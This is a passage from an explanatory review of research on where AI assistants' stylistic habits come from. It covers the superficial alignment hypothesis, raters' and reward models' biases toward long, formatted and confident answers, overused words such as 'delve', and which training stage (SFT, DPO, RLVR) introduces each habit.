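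The copies picked up ChatGPT's style but not its ability. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues suggest this is because the copies sound fluent and confident, and workers without expertise or much time miss the errors. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on ChatGPT's answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Training instead on 6,000 examples of that kind of question raised the two models' scores to 22% and 27%.

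LIMA's evaluation also relied on crowd workers. If those workers judged answers mostly on style, LIMA's good results are better evidence that a thousand demonstrations teach style than that they make an assistant as capable as its rivals.

### The words that change

Another way to test the inference is to find the exact words where a base model and its assistant version differ. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave 1,000 prompts to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and had it always output its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the same answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's token.

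The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues called the remaining 7.8% "shifted". Many of the shifted tokens came from greetings, transitions, warnings and refusals, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", or were the "1" that starts a numbered list. The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that stated facts. They disagreed most near the beginning of answers and less as the answers went on.

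In a 250-token answer, these figures leave about 20 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose. At every position, though, the base model was continuing text that the assistant had written, so this agreement doesn't mean it already had more than nine-tenths of the style. Once an answer contains "Here are some tips" and a "1", almost any language model will continue with a list, so the whole list counts as agreement even though a few shifted tokens caused it. Ranks also hide changes in confidence, because two models can agree on the most likely next word when one gives it a probability of 30% and the other 99%.

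Llama 2 Chat was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so either could have caused its shifted words. The researchers also examined Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only SFT. Both models had similarly few shifted tokens, and many of the same words shifted most often, including "However", "cannot" and "Here". So demonstrations are enough to cause this kind of change. Vicuna is weaker evidence than Mistral-Instruct because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have passed on the effects of OpenAI's preference training.

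### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues then put examples in the base model's prompt without changing its weights. The prompt contains some general instructions and three questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. The answers generally restate the question in a friendly way, give numbered points that each start with a topic, and end with a short summary. The researchers chose lists because ChatGPT and similar assistants use them so often. They attribute this to reward models trained on human feedback. As with Vicuna, the demonstrations imitate a style that preference training may have shaped.

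GPT-4 rated how engaging the results were on a scale from 1 to 5. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 3.09 with no examples, 3.23 with plainly written ones and 4.65 with the styled prompt. Llama 2 Chat scored 4.70. Examples made little difference here unless they were written in the right style.

The styled prompt also included instructions, which might have accounted for some of its effect. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Mistral base model. Removing the instructions hardly affected the model's scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10.

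They also mismatched the questions and answers in the prompt. Mistral's first answers scored 6.99 with the three correct examples and 6.94 when the prompt held the answers without their questions. The score fell to 6.24 with answers to different questions of the same type. With answers from another category, whose style was also wrong for the question, it fell to 4.13, far below the 6.52 Mistral scored with no examples. The model seems to follow the style of whatever answers it sees, even when that style doesn't suit the question.

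A base model given three examples still falls short of a finished assistant. With the styled prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 6.84 on first answers, against 8.29 for Meta's own assistant version. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first answers and 5.04 on follow-up questions, against 8.96 and 9.03 for the assistant version. Adding more good examples helped only up to a total of between 10 and 30. Zhao and colleagues also traced part of the original success to how the text was sampled. With no examples but the same sampling settings as Lin and colleagues, the Mistral base model already scored 6.61.

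The three examples did not make the base model's answers as long as the assistant's. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared answers to 50 open-ended questions. Llama 2's base model averaged 149 words on its own and 261 with the styled prompt, while Llama 2 Chat averaged 552. Other examples might still teach length, since these three were written by people and not taken from Llama 2 Chat's answers. When Lake and colleagues chose better examples and added hints about which words to use, the base model's answers resembled Llama 2 Chat's about as much as two of Llama 2 Chat's answers resembled each other. The base model could therefore already produce much of the assistant's writing, though the hints gave it help that the examples did not.

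Prompting may also be a poor guide to training. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared the changes that fine-tuning and prompt examples make to a model's internal activity in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Part of the change each method makes is the same for every input, and for the two methods these constant parts pointed in almost unrelated directions. Examples in the prompt can show which styles a base model can produce, but not how many demonstrations SFT needs to make one of those styles the default.

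### Format settles before ability does

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have mostly attacked its claims about ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked answers. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on a mathematics test, and the mathematics version scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the chatty LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the more accurate mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

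That didn't happen on every task. On questions that require combining two facts, the LIMA version was again less accurate (21% against 36%), but GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

They also came close to measuring how many examples a model needs to learn a format. They trained models on 100 examples, on 1,000 and on full datasets of several thousand, and had GPT-4o sort the mistakes. Formatting errors dropped sharply with 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Fewer than 100 examples might have been enough for the format, but they didn't test smaller sets. But this was a single rigid format, in which every answer splits the question into smaller questions, works through them and states the result after a marker. An assistant's style consists of many habits, and many of these, such as using lists or expressing sympathy,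 suit some answers and not others. There's no reason to expect a hundred examples to teach a model all these habits and when to use them.

Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but the version they criticize is stronger than the original. In their version, models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and a few examples are enough to bring performance on a task to its maximum. Their results are strong evidence against the claim about a few examples, but they agree with LIMA about style.

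### Newer models and harder styles

Part of the dispute came from loose wording, according to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They propose to measure how much information a base model needs before it can do a task. For a model θ and a target score δ,

C(task, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ with access to θ

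The program might contain a prompt, a set of compressed demonstrations or some extra weights, and researchers can compare all three by measuring the program's length in bits. The hypothesis is that a base model makes the necessary program short for many tasks that would be complex without it. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so researchers can only report the shortest program they have found.

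A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3, a recent open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2% on school mathematics. Getting much beyond 78% seemed to require considerably more information than any of the tested programs contained. This largely reconciles the two sides, because a few examples can be enough for a good score but far too few for the best one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, many of them about the form of the answer. The best scores took programs of just over 10 million bits, or more than a megabyte. LIMA's six structured examples may have been enough for a marketing plan, but reliably producing whatever format a user asks for takes far more information. A fixed habit should need much less, since one short rule covers every answer, but the researchers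 did not test one.

Gröger and colleagues' experiments on 18 models, several of them recent, provide some support for that. They trained small sets of extra weights to make a model answer in a given language, persona or format. Then they replaced the effect of those weights with its average, so that every prompt received the same adjustment. This constant adjustment kept about 87% of the improvement. It kept 69% when training could alter the weights more freely, so the result depends somewhat on the method. If one constant adjustment accounts for most of a style, each demonstration in a uniform set teaches much the same thing, which would help explain why LIMA worked with so few.

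This kind of push works only if the base model already has the behaviour. Gröger and colleagues tried it on early checkpoints of Olmo 2, using 42 writing systems such as Thai script. A constant push could bring out only 7 or 8 of them after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but at least 38 after 105 billion.

An individual's voice is harder to teach than an assistant's. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of someone's emails, blog posts or other writing, and found that they still struggled to imitate the person's style. More samples may not solve the problem. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) put up to 20 excerpts by an author into the prompt and got the best results with five. Both findings concern prompting. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports expert-level imitation after fine-tuning GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, but a book contains far more text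 than a few emails. An individual's voice probably takes more data to teach because it is much rarer on the web than an assistant's polite, orderly manner.

None of this newer work repeats LIMA's experiment and properly measures length, lists, openings and closings after 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. We therefore only know that a thousand worked once, and the minimum for a general assistant style could well be lower. It probably also depends on how consistent the demonstrations are. *SCAR* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data by the consistency of its style, builds on the observation that GPT-3.5's answers tend to share bullet points and stock transitions, while answers by many different people vary. Zhou and colleagues made their data consistent by filtering strictly and writing 200 answers that followed one plan. A company with dozens of writers needs another method, and the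 obvious one is written guidelines.

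## Which stylistic habits do preference labels reward?

Preference labels mostly reward long answers with headings, lists and bold text, and they also favor answers that sound confident. This bias is often slight in the labels, but reward models exaggerate it and further training exaggerates it again. The evidence that raters like the words assistants overuse, such as "underscore", is much weaker, and preferences about tone can be opposite in different datasets. Much of this taste does not come from guidelines, because it also appears where people had none, as when visitors to a website upvote answers.

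### Length

Answers usually get longer during RLHF. To find out how much of RLHF's benefit comes from this added length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 examples from human raters who judged long answers to questions. The Stack Exchange set has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, with the more upvoted answer in each pair treated as the preferred one. RLCD uses no raters. Instead, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" used to make one worse.

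The researchers first sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of SFT and RLHF answers within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored almost no better after RLHF, so nearly all the gain in reward came from writing more. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

One formula scores an answer by how close its length is to a target, which is between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and the score falls steadily as the answer gets longer or shorter. Models trained with this formula as the reward beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model about as often as models trained with a real reward model.

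| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT: ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
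| Win rate against SFT: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

OpenAI models stood in for human raters in these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves. But length alone doesn't explain their choices. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary RLHF model, and still won 56% of the time. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%, so training for length must have improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the reference model rules out repetitive padding, so the model has to add detail to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. On these datasets, RLHF achieved little that a length target couldn't, but that doesn't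 mean raters care only about length.

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, 55.7% of the time, yet length dominated the reward model's scores. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair and found that it stayed low for most of them. The model was confidently right mostly on pairs in which raters had preferred the longer answer, and confidently wrong mostly on pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model that can't easily detect better reasons for a preference will rely on it.

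The length bias was hard to remove. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward barely changed. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so without length as a cue it predicted raters' choices only slightly better than chance. Tripling the penalty for straying from the reference model cut WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but ordinary RLHF's answers beat them 55% of the time.

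*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that build a correction for length into training. ODIN trains a reward model to separate length from quality, and several variants of DPO include length in the loss. Engineers can use these methods to shorten an assistant's answers without changing the raters' guidelines or labels. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers, has a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

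People can prefer longer answers without a guideline telling them to. Upvoters on Stack Exchange were not following a company's rating instructions. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Some of that gap may exist because the longer answers were more complete.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

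Zhang and colleagues measured preferences for format in two ways, first by comparing the chosen and rejected answers in existing datasets. Arena's human voters and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are". GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. However, better models may simply use more lists, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

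In the second test, the researchers took answers that had a feature, made copies without it, and asked each judge to choose between the two. They built 200 such pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time.

| How often the version with the feature wins | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
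| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

This test covered only models, so there is no comparable figure for people. The last three rows are publicly available models for judging answers, and their preferences vary widely. One picked the version with an emoji 97% of the time and another 15%, so a developer's choice of reward model could determine whether an assistant uses emojis. Correcting other biases doesn't necessarily reduce the preference for lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, picked the version with a list 84% of the time, up from 68.5% for FsfairX.

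Formatting can also outweigh differences in quality. One question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers gave 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. After the researchers put key terms in the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that answer instead.

Instructions to the judge may weaken this bias. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the highest average won. None of these criteria concerns layout. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in this dataset, and its chosen answers were only 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, whose judges were asked for a general preference. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so this isn't a clean test of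 the instructions, but it suggests that guidelines could reduce a habit without mentioning it, by directing the judge to other qualities.

Very little data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained the feature they were testing, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that feature, with the answer that had it marked as preferred. Adding such pairs for lists, equal to 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, and the same share of pairs for bold text raised its win rate from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs are unusually informative because only the tested feature could explain the preference.

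The researchers then used these reward models to train assistants. They had the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3 write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The trained model used more bold text and lists whichever reward model scored the answers, including the one whose training data had contained neither.

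Iterative DPO, which repeats the training on fresh answers, strengthened the effect. One round of 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single DPO run on 60,000, and further rounds increased it well beyond that. RLHF also produced more bias than the single DPO run. Best-of-N selection exploits the same weakness without any training. If a fifth of a model's answers contain a list and answers with lists always win, the best of 5 will contain one 67% of the time, and the best of 16 will 97% of the time.

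Developers can remove much of this bias without discarding the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of list items. The win rate fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold and from 92.5% to 53% for lists, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

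### Words that assistants overuse

Some words became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped since 2020 for no obvious reason, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words.

To test whether raters might have caused this, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts of the same paper, one with several of these words and one with none. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. But when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the abstract without the words, while the other pairs split almost evenly. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also criticise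 their own design because they had told ChatGPT to work particular words into each abstract, and an abstract reads badly when a required word, such as "surpasses", doesn't fit the paper's content.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided forcing words into the text. Juzek and Ward listed the words that the assistant version of Llama 3.2 uses more than its base version. For each of 50 papers, the assistant version then wrote 500 abstracts from the same keywords. The researchers dropped abstracts that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 notorious words. They scored the rest by how many of the listed words each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had grown most. For the 30 papers in the final experiment, participants compared a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of almost the same length.

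Companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. They asked participants only which text they "overall prefer", and excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. In 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants favoured the abstract with more of the listed words.

A chi-square test puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 1%, but it treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for these repeated ratings, but the test they reported from it compares the share of votes with zero rather than with half. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. This is below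 the usual threshold for significance. The preference may be real, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

The preference for these words, if real, is small. At β = 0.1, preference optimisation would multiply the odds of an abstract rich in them by about 2.6, whereas Llama's assistant version uses "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version. A lower β, repeated rounds of optimisation, the written demonstrations or stronger preferences among the original raters could account for the rest.

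The word "nuanced" makes the result harder to interpret. Its use grew the most of any word on the list, to about 84 times the base version's rate. Yet in pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained it, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that abstract, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. "Nuanced" may have become another word people associate with AI. If so, experiments run after the public learned to recognise AI prose may underestimate how much earlier raters liked it.

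The participants' instructions did not mention vocabulary, so any preference for certain words was their own. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat some words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer, but they did not test this explanation. They also searched several national varieties of English and found no support for another theory, that words like "delve" are more common in the English of the countries where raters live.

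### Reading preferences from the labels

These experiments start with a suspected habit, while other methods start with the labels and look for preferences that would explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025) searches for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices. The list resembles a set of guidelines, but it is written after the raters have made their choices.

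Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built on that method in *Feedback Forensics*. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which one shows more of a trait, such as confidence, and the researchers compare its decisions with the human choices. They give each trait a strength between −1 and 1, based on both how often the answers in a pair differ in that trait and how closely it matches the human choices. If a trait differed in every pair, a strength of 0.17 would mean people chose the answer with more of it 58.5% of the time.

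In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the strongest preferences were for structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Confident statements scored 0.10, while acknowledging uncertainty scored −0.05. Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, which is close to zero but among the lowest scores of any trait. Arena votes therefore give no evidence that people reward closing offers like the one our pupil received.

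The same voters preferred concise answers (0.10) and slightly disliked formal language (−0.08) for professional emails, but preferred longer, more formal and more structured answers for CVs and cover letters. Training an assistant with a reward model that learns only an average preference across kinds of writing will make some of its emails too long.

Experts shared these preferences, but less strongly. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several judges rate the same answers, verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Scores for structured formatting followed the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Replacing human raters with a model like GPT-4 Turbo would then strengthen the preference for long, structured answers.

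Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, identified traits from the preference data instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. With their settings, this small network describes each pair using about 4 of 32 recurring features. A language model then named each feature from examples, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. In predicting which answer won, these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

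### Where the datasets disagree

Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers were consistently preferred. The estimates control for length, so the preference for formatting is not just a side effect of a preference for longer answers. Other stylistic preferences varied by dataset.

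| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
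| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Arena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while raters in PRISM, a dataset about controversial subjects, strongly dislike one. Findeis and colleagues also found that PRISM's raters prefer politer and less casual language. The subject probably matters, since a joke that works in a casual chat may seem out of place in a conversation about abortion. Developers often mix datasets, and opposite preferences can then cancel out or affect a model's tone in unintended ways.

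Raters for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received exactly the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the datasets recorded different kinds of preference. PRISM sampled its answers from 21 models, so they varied in tone, style and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers expressing different values, so they varied more in content and less in style. No one could have predicted this difference from the instruction alone, without also knowing which models wrote the answers and how.

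Raters within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, they disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bullet points. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs, even though the group as a whole strongly favoured bullets. A model trained on the pooled labels will mostly use bullets, even for people who prefer paragraphs.

Popular taste also doesn't determine the style of the models a company releases. Findeis and colleagues compared several models from 2025 with GPT-4o on the same 500 Arena prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more bold and italic text than GPT-4o (0.69), and GPT-5 used far less (−0.65). Meta had two versions of Llama 4 Maverick in use at about the same time, one on Chatbot Arena and one for public download. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95).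 A change in public taste can't explain these differences, so they must come from Meta's decisions.

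## At which training stage do stylistic habits appear?

In open models with a public checkpoint after every training stage, many distinctive habits first become noticeable after SFT. Preference optimisation then strengthens some and weakens others. Response length is a partial exception, since RLHF can more than double it after SFT. The evidence comes mainly from two small models, and at least one habit of commercial assistants is rare in models like these.

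Much of the wider discussion relies on the simpler method of comparing a base model with the finished assistant. That method can't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preference comparisons, because developers train on both in between.

### Two causes between two measurements

Suppose a base model opens 2% of its answers to questions like our pupil's with sympathy, and the finished assistant opens 60% that way. SFT may have raised the figure to 58% and preference optimisation added the last two points, or SFT may have raised it only to 5% and preference optimisation added the other 55. Telling these cases apart requires the SFT checkpoint, which companies rarely release.

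The problem affects a recent attempt to trace the words that assistants overuse. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, took 42,000 biomedical abstracts from the decade before ChatGPT and cut each in half. The base and assistant versions of six models continued the first half, and the researchers compared the results with the human second half. For each word, they counted how often it appeared in a 50-word window taken from the same relative position in all three texts. Call those shares H for the human text, B for the base model and I for the assistant. Their score, the Triangulated Preference Shift, is

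score = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The score is the assistant's rate minus the human or base-model rate, whichever is higher, minus any amount by which the base model's rate exceeds the human rate. For example, a word found in 10% of human windows, 12% of base-model windows and 20% of assistant windows scores 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.

Subtracting the base models' overuse of a word from the assistants' helps show whether later training caused it. On average, "suggest" appears in 9.3 points more of the assistants' windows than of the human ones, but the base models overuse it by 9.6 points, so later training can't be the cause. Assistants overuse "furthermore" by 7.7 points, and 7.5 of those remain in the final score. "Highlight", "potential" and "crucial" also score highly, although the top three words are "to", "these" and "this", which few readers would notice. The researchers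 always took each model's most probable next word, which may exaggerate overuse in both base models and assistants.

The score measures change after the base stage, so it does not isolate the effects of preference learning, although Juzek and colleagues present it that way. It comes from finished assistants, which have usually been through both SFT and preference optimisation. In the example, SFT alone could have taken the word from 12% to 20%, and the score would still be 6 points. The paper's conclusion is more careful and refers to the "instruction/preference stage" as one thing. They also propose checking the score against the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models. This could show whether a word is common in the demonstrations or in the chosen answers. The method also misses opening phrases such as "Certainly, here is", because the researchers deleted them before counting.

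*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Base models and their finished versions continued the same human-written essays, stories, articles and abstracts at roughly the same length. Pangram, the most accurate detector tested, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the finished models'. The style Pangram detects is therefore mostly absent from base models.

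Part of that gap comes from the prompts, since the finished models received instructions in a chat format and the base models received plain text to continue. When the researchers gave three finished models the plain text as well, the gap narrowed, but Pangram and the other detectors still flagged their output at rates 31 to 90 points above the base models'. So training after the base stage has a large effect on style. Anand and colleagues say they can't attribute this effect to a single source. It could come from demonstrations, preference training, safety policies or the chat format, and they say that separating these would take controlled training runs that vary one at a time.

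### Twenty-five measures at successive checkpoints

To measure style at each training stage, Qiu and colleagues applied their 25 measures to public checkpoints of OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, and Tülu 3, with 8 billion, both from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Each has a base model and three later checkpoints, taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from automatic checks, such as testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. The comparison covers 263 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 usable answers from every checkpoint. The researchers had removed any request for a particular style or format.

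The step from base model to SFT is the hardest to measure. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so Qiu and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, with bold text and lists in one version and plain text in the other. With plain examples, a filter still rejected 24% of answers from OLMo's base model and 18% from Tülu's as irrelevant, unfinished or cluttered with stray text. A base model also copies the layout of the examples in its prompt, so its use of lists partly reflects the researchers' choice of examples. They therefore treat the base model only as a reference point, and their firmest comparisons begin at the SFT checkpoint.

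Researchers measured how much OLMo's answers differed from Tülu's answers to the same prompts at each training stage. Many of the differences in layout, vocabulary, openings and closings became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later training changed them in different directions.

| Feature | How the gap between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 changes after SFT |
|---|---|
| Stock openings, such as "Sure!" | Wider by the final checkpoint |
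| Stock closings, such as an offer of more help | Wider by the final checkpoint |
| Headers | Wider by the final checkpoint |
| List items per 100 words | Narrower |
| Variety of vocabulary | Wider after DPO, then narrower after RLVR |
| Overall meaning | Narrower: 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO, 0.164 after RLVR |

Length is one of the 25 measures, but the researchers don't single it out when they discuss the stages. Experiments by Singhal and colleagues provide better evidence, where RLHF more than doubled the length of an SFT model's answers on one dataset and increased it by about a quarter on another.

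A gap between two models is not the same as the frequency of a habit. If one model uses headers in a share a of its answers and the other in a share b, then two answers, one from each, disagree about headers with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

If two models each use headers 10% of the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them will use headers in 18% of comparisons, and the figure is the same if each uses them 90% of the time. The narrowing gap in lists could therefore mean that both models started using more lists or that both started using fewer. A wider gap in closings could mean that one model started ending with questions or that the other stopped. The second explanation is worth considering because Chatbot Arena votes showed no sign that people reward closing questions.

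A single preference could produce these mixed results, so each feature may not need its own explanation. Preference optimisation multiplies the odds of a habit, so its effect depends on how often the model showed that habit after SFT. For example, suppose two hypothetical models use headers in 5% and 30% of their answers after SFT, and both are then trained on the same preference for headers.

| | First model | Second model | Gap |
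|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Odds multiplied by 5 | 21% | 68% | 47 points |
| Odds multiplied by 100 | 84% | 98% | 14 points |

A moderate push nearly doubles the gap, and a strong push shrinks it to just over half its original size. In OLMo and Tülu, headers may have received a moderate push and lists a strong one. The two models also had different preference data, which could produce the same pattern on its own. Either way, a difference that grows during preference optimisation could have begun in the demonstrations.

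Qiu and colleagues found a similar split across model generations when they compared five families of open models from different developers, released between 2024 and 2026. The families became more alike in their use of lists, where the typical gap between them fell by 40%, but the gap grew by 85% for stock openings and by 169% for stock closings. The researchers warn that model size and architecture also changed over this period, so nobody can attribute the trend to one training stage.

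### A favourite word, and habits that overshoot

*The One-Word Census* (2026), which provides some of the clearest stage-by-stage figures, asked 105 language models for one-word answers and measured how often they agreed. The prompt "Pick a word" has no single correct answer, so a model's choice is almost purely habit. The study gave this prompt to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, about 200 times.

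The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO cut it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. More generally, in all three of the pipelines with intermediate checkpoints, most of the shift towards the answers that other models give happened during SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little after that, and in Tülu they moved the model slightly away from the common answers. Part of the jump at SFT occurred because the base model was continuing text and had not yet learned to answer, a problem that affects every comparison with a base model.

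The word "serendipity" is rare in OLMo's demonstrations, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million, or about one in 5,400. But SFT teaches the probability of an answer given its prompt, so the word's overall frequency is the wrong guide here. Some demonstrations involve a simulated tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is its most frequent result, with 21 appearances. Examples like those may have mattered far more than the word's overall frequency, though the study doesn't test this by retraining the model without them.

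SFT can also make a habit more common than it was in the demonstrations. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained a model on human comments about essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's. The model also used fewer different words than the human writers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, SFT also made bold text more common than it was in the demonstrations.

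These overshoots make it harder to infer a habit's source from a finished model. If an assistant asks far more questions than its demonstrations do, the excess may not come from the raters, since the essay model overshot without any. The formula for SFT describes a perfect fit to the data, but a real model can settle on a few common patterns and use them too often.

### Why narrower answers are not the same as a style

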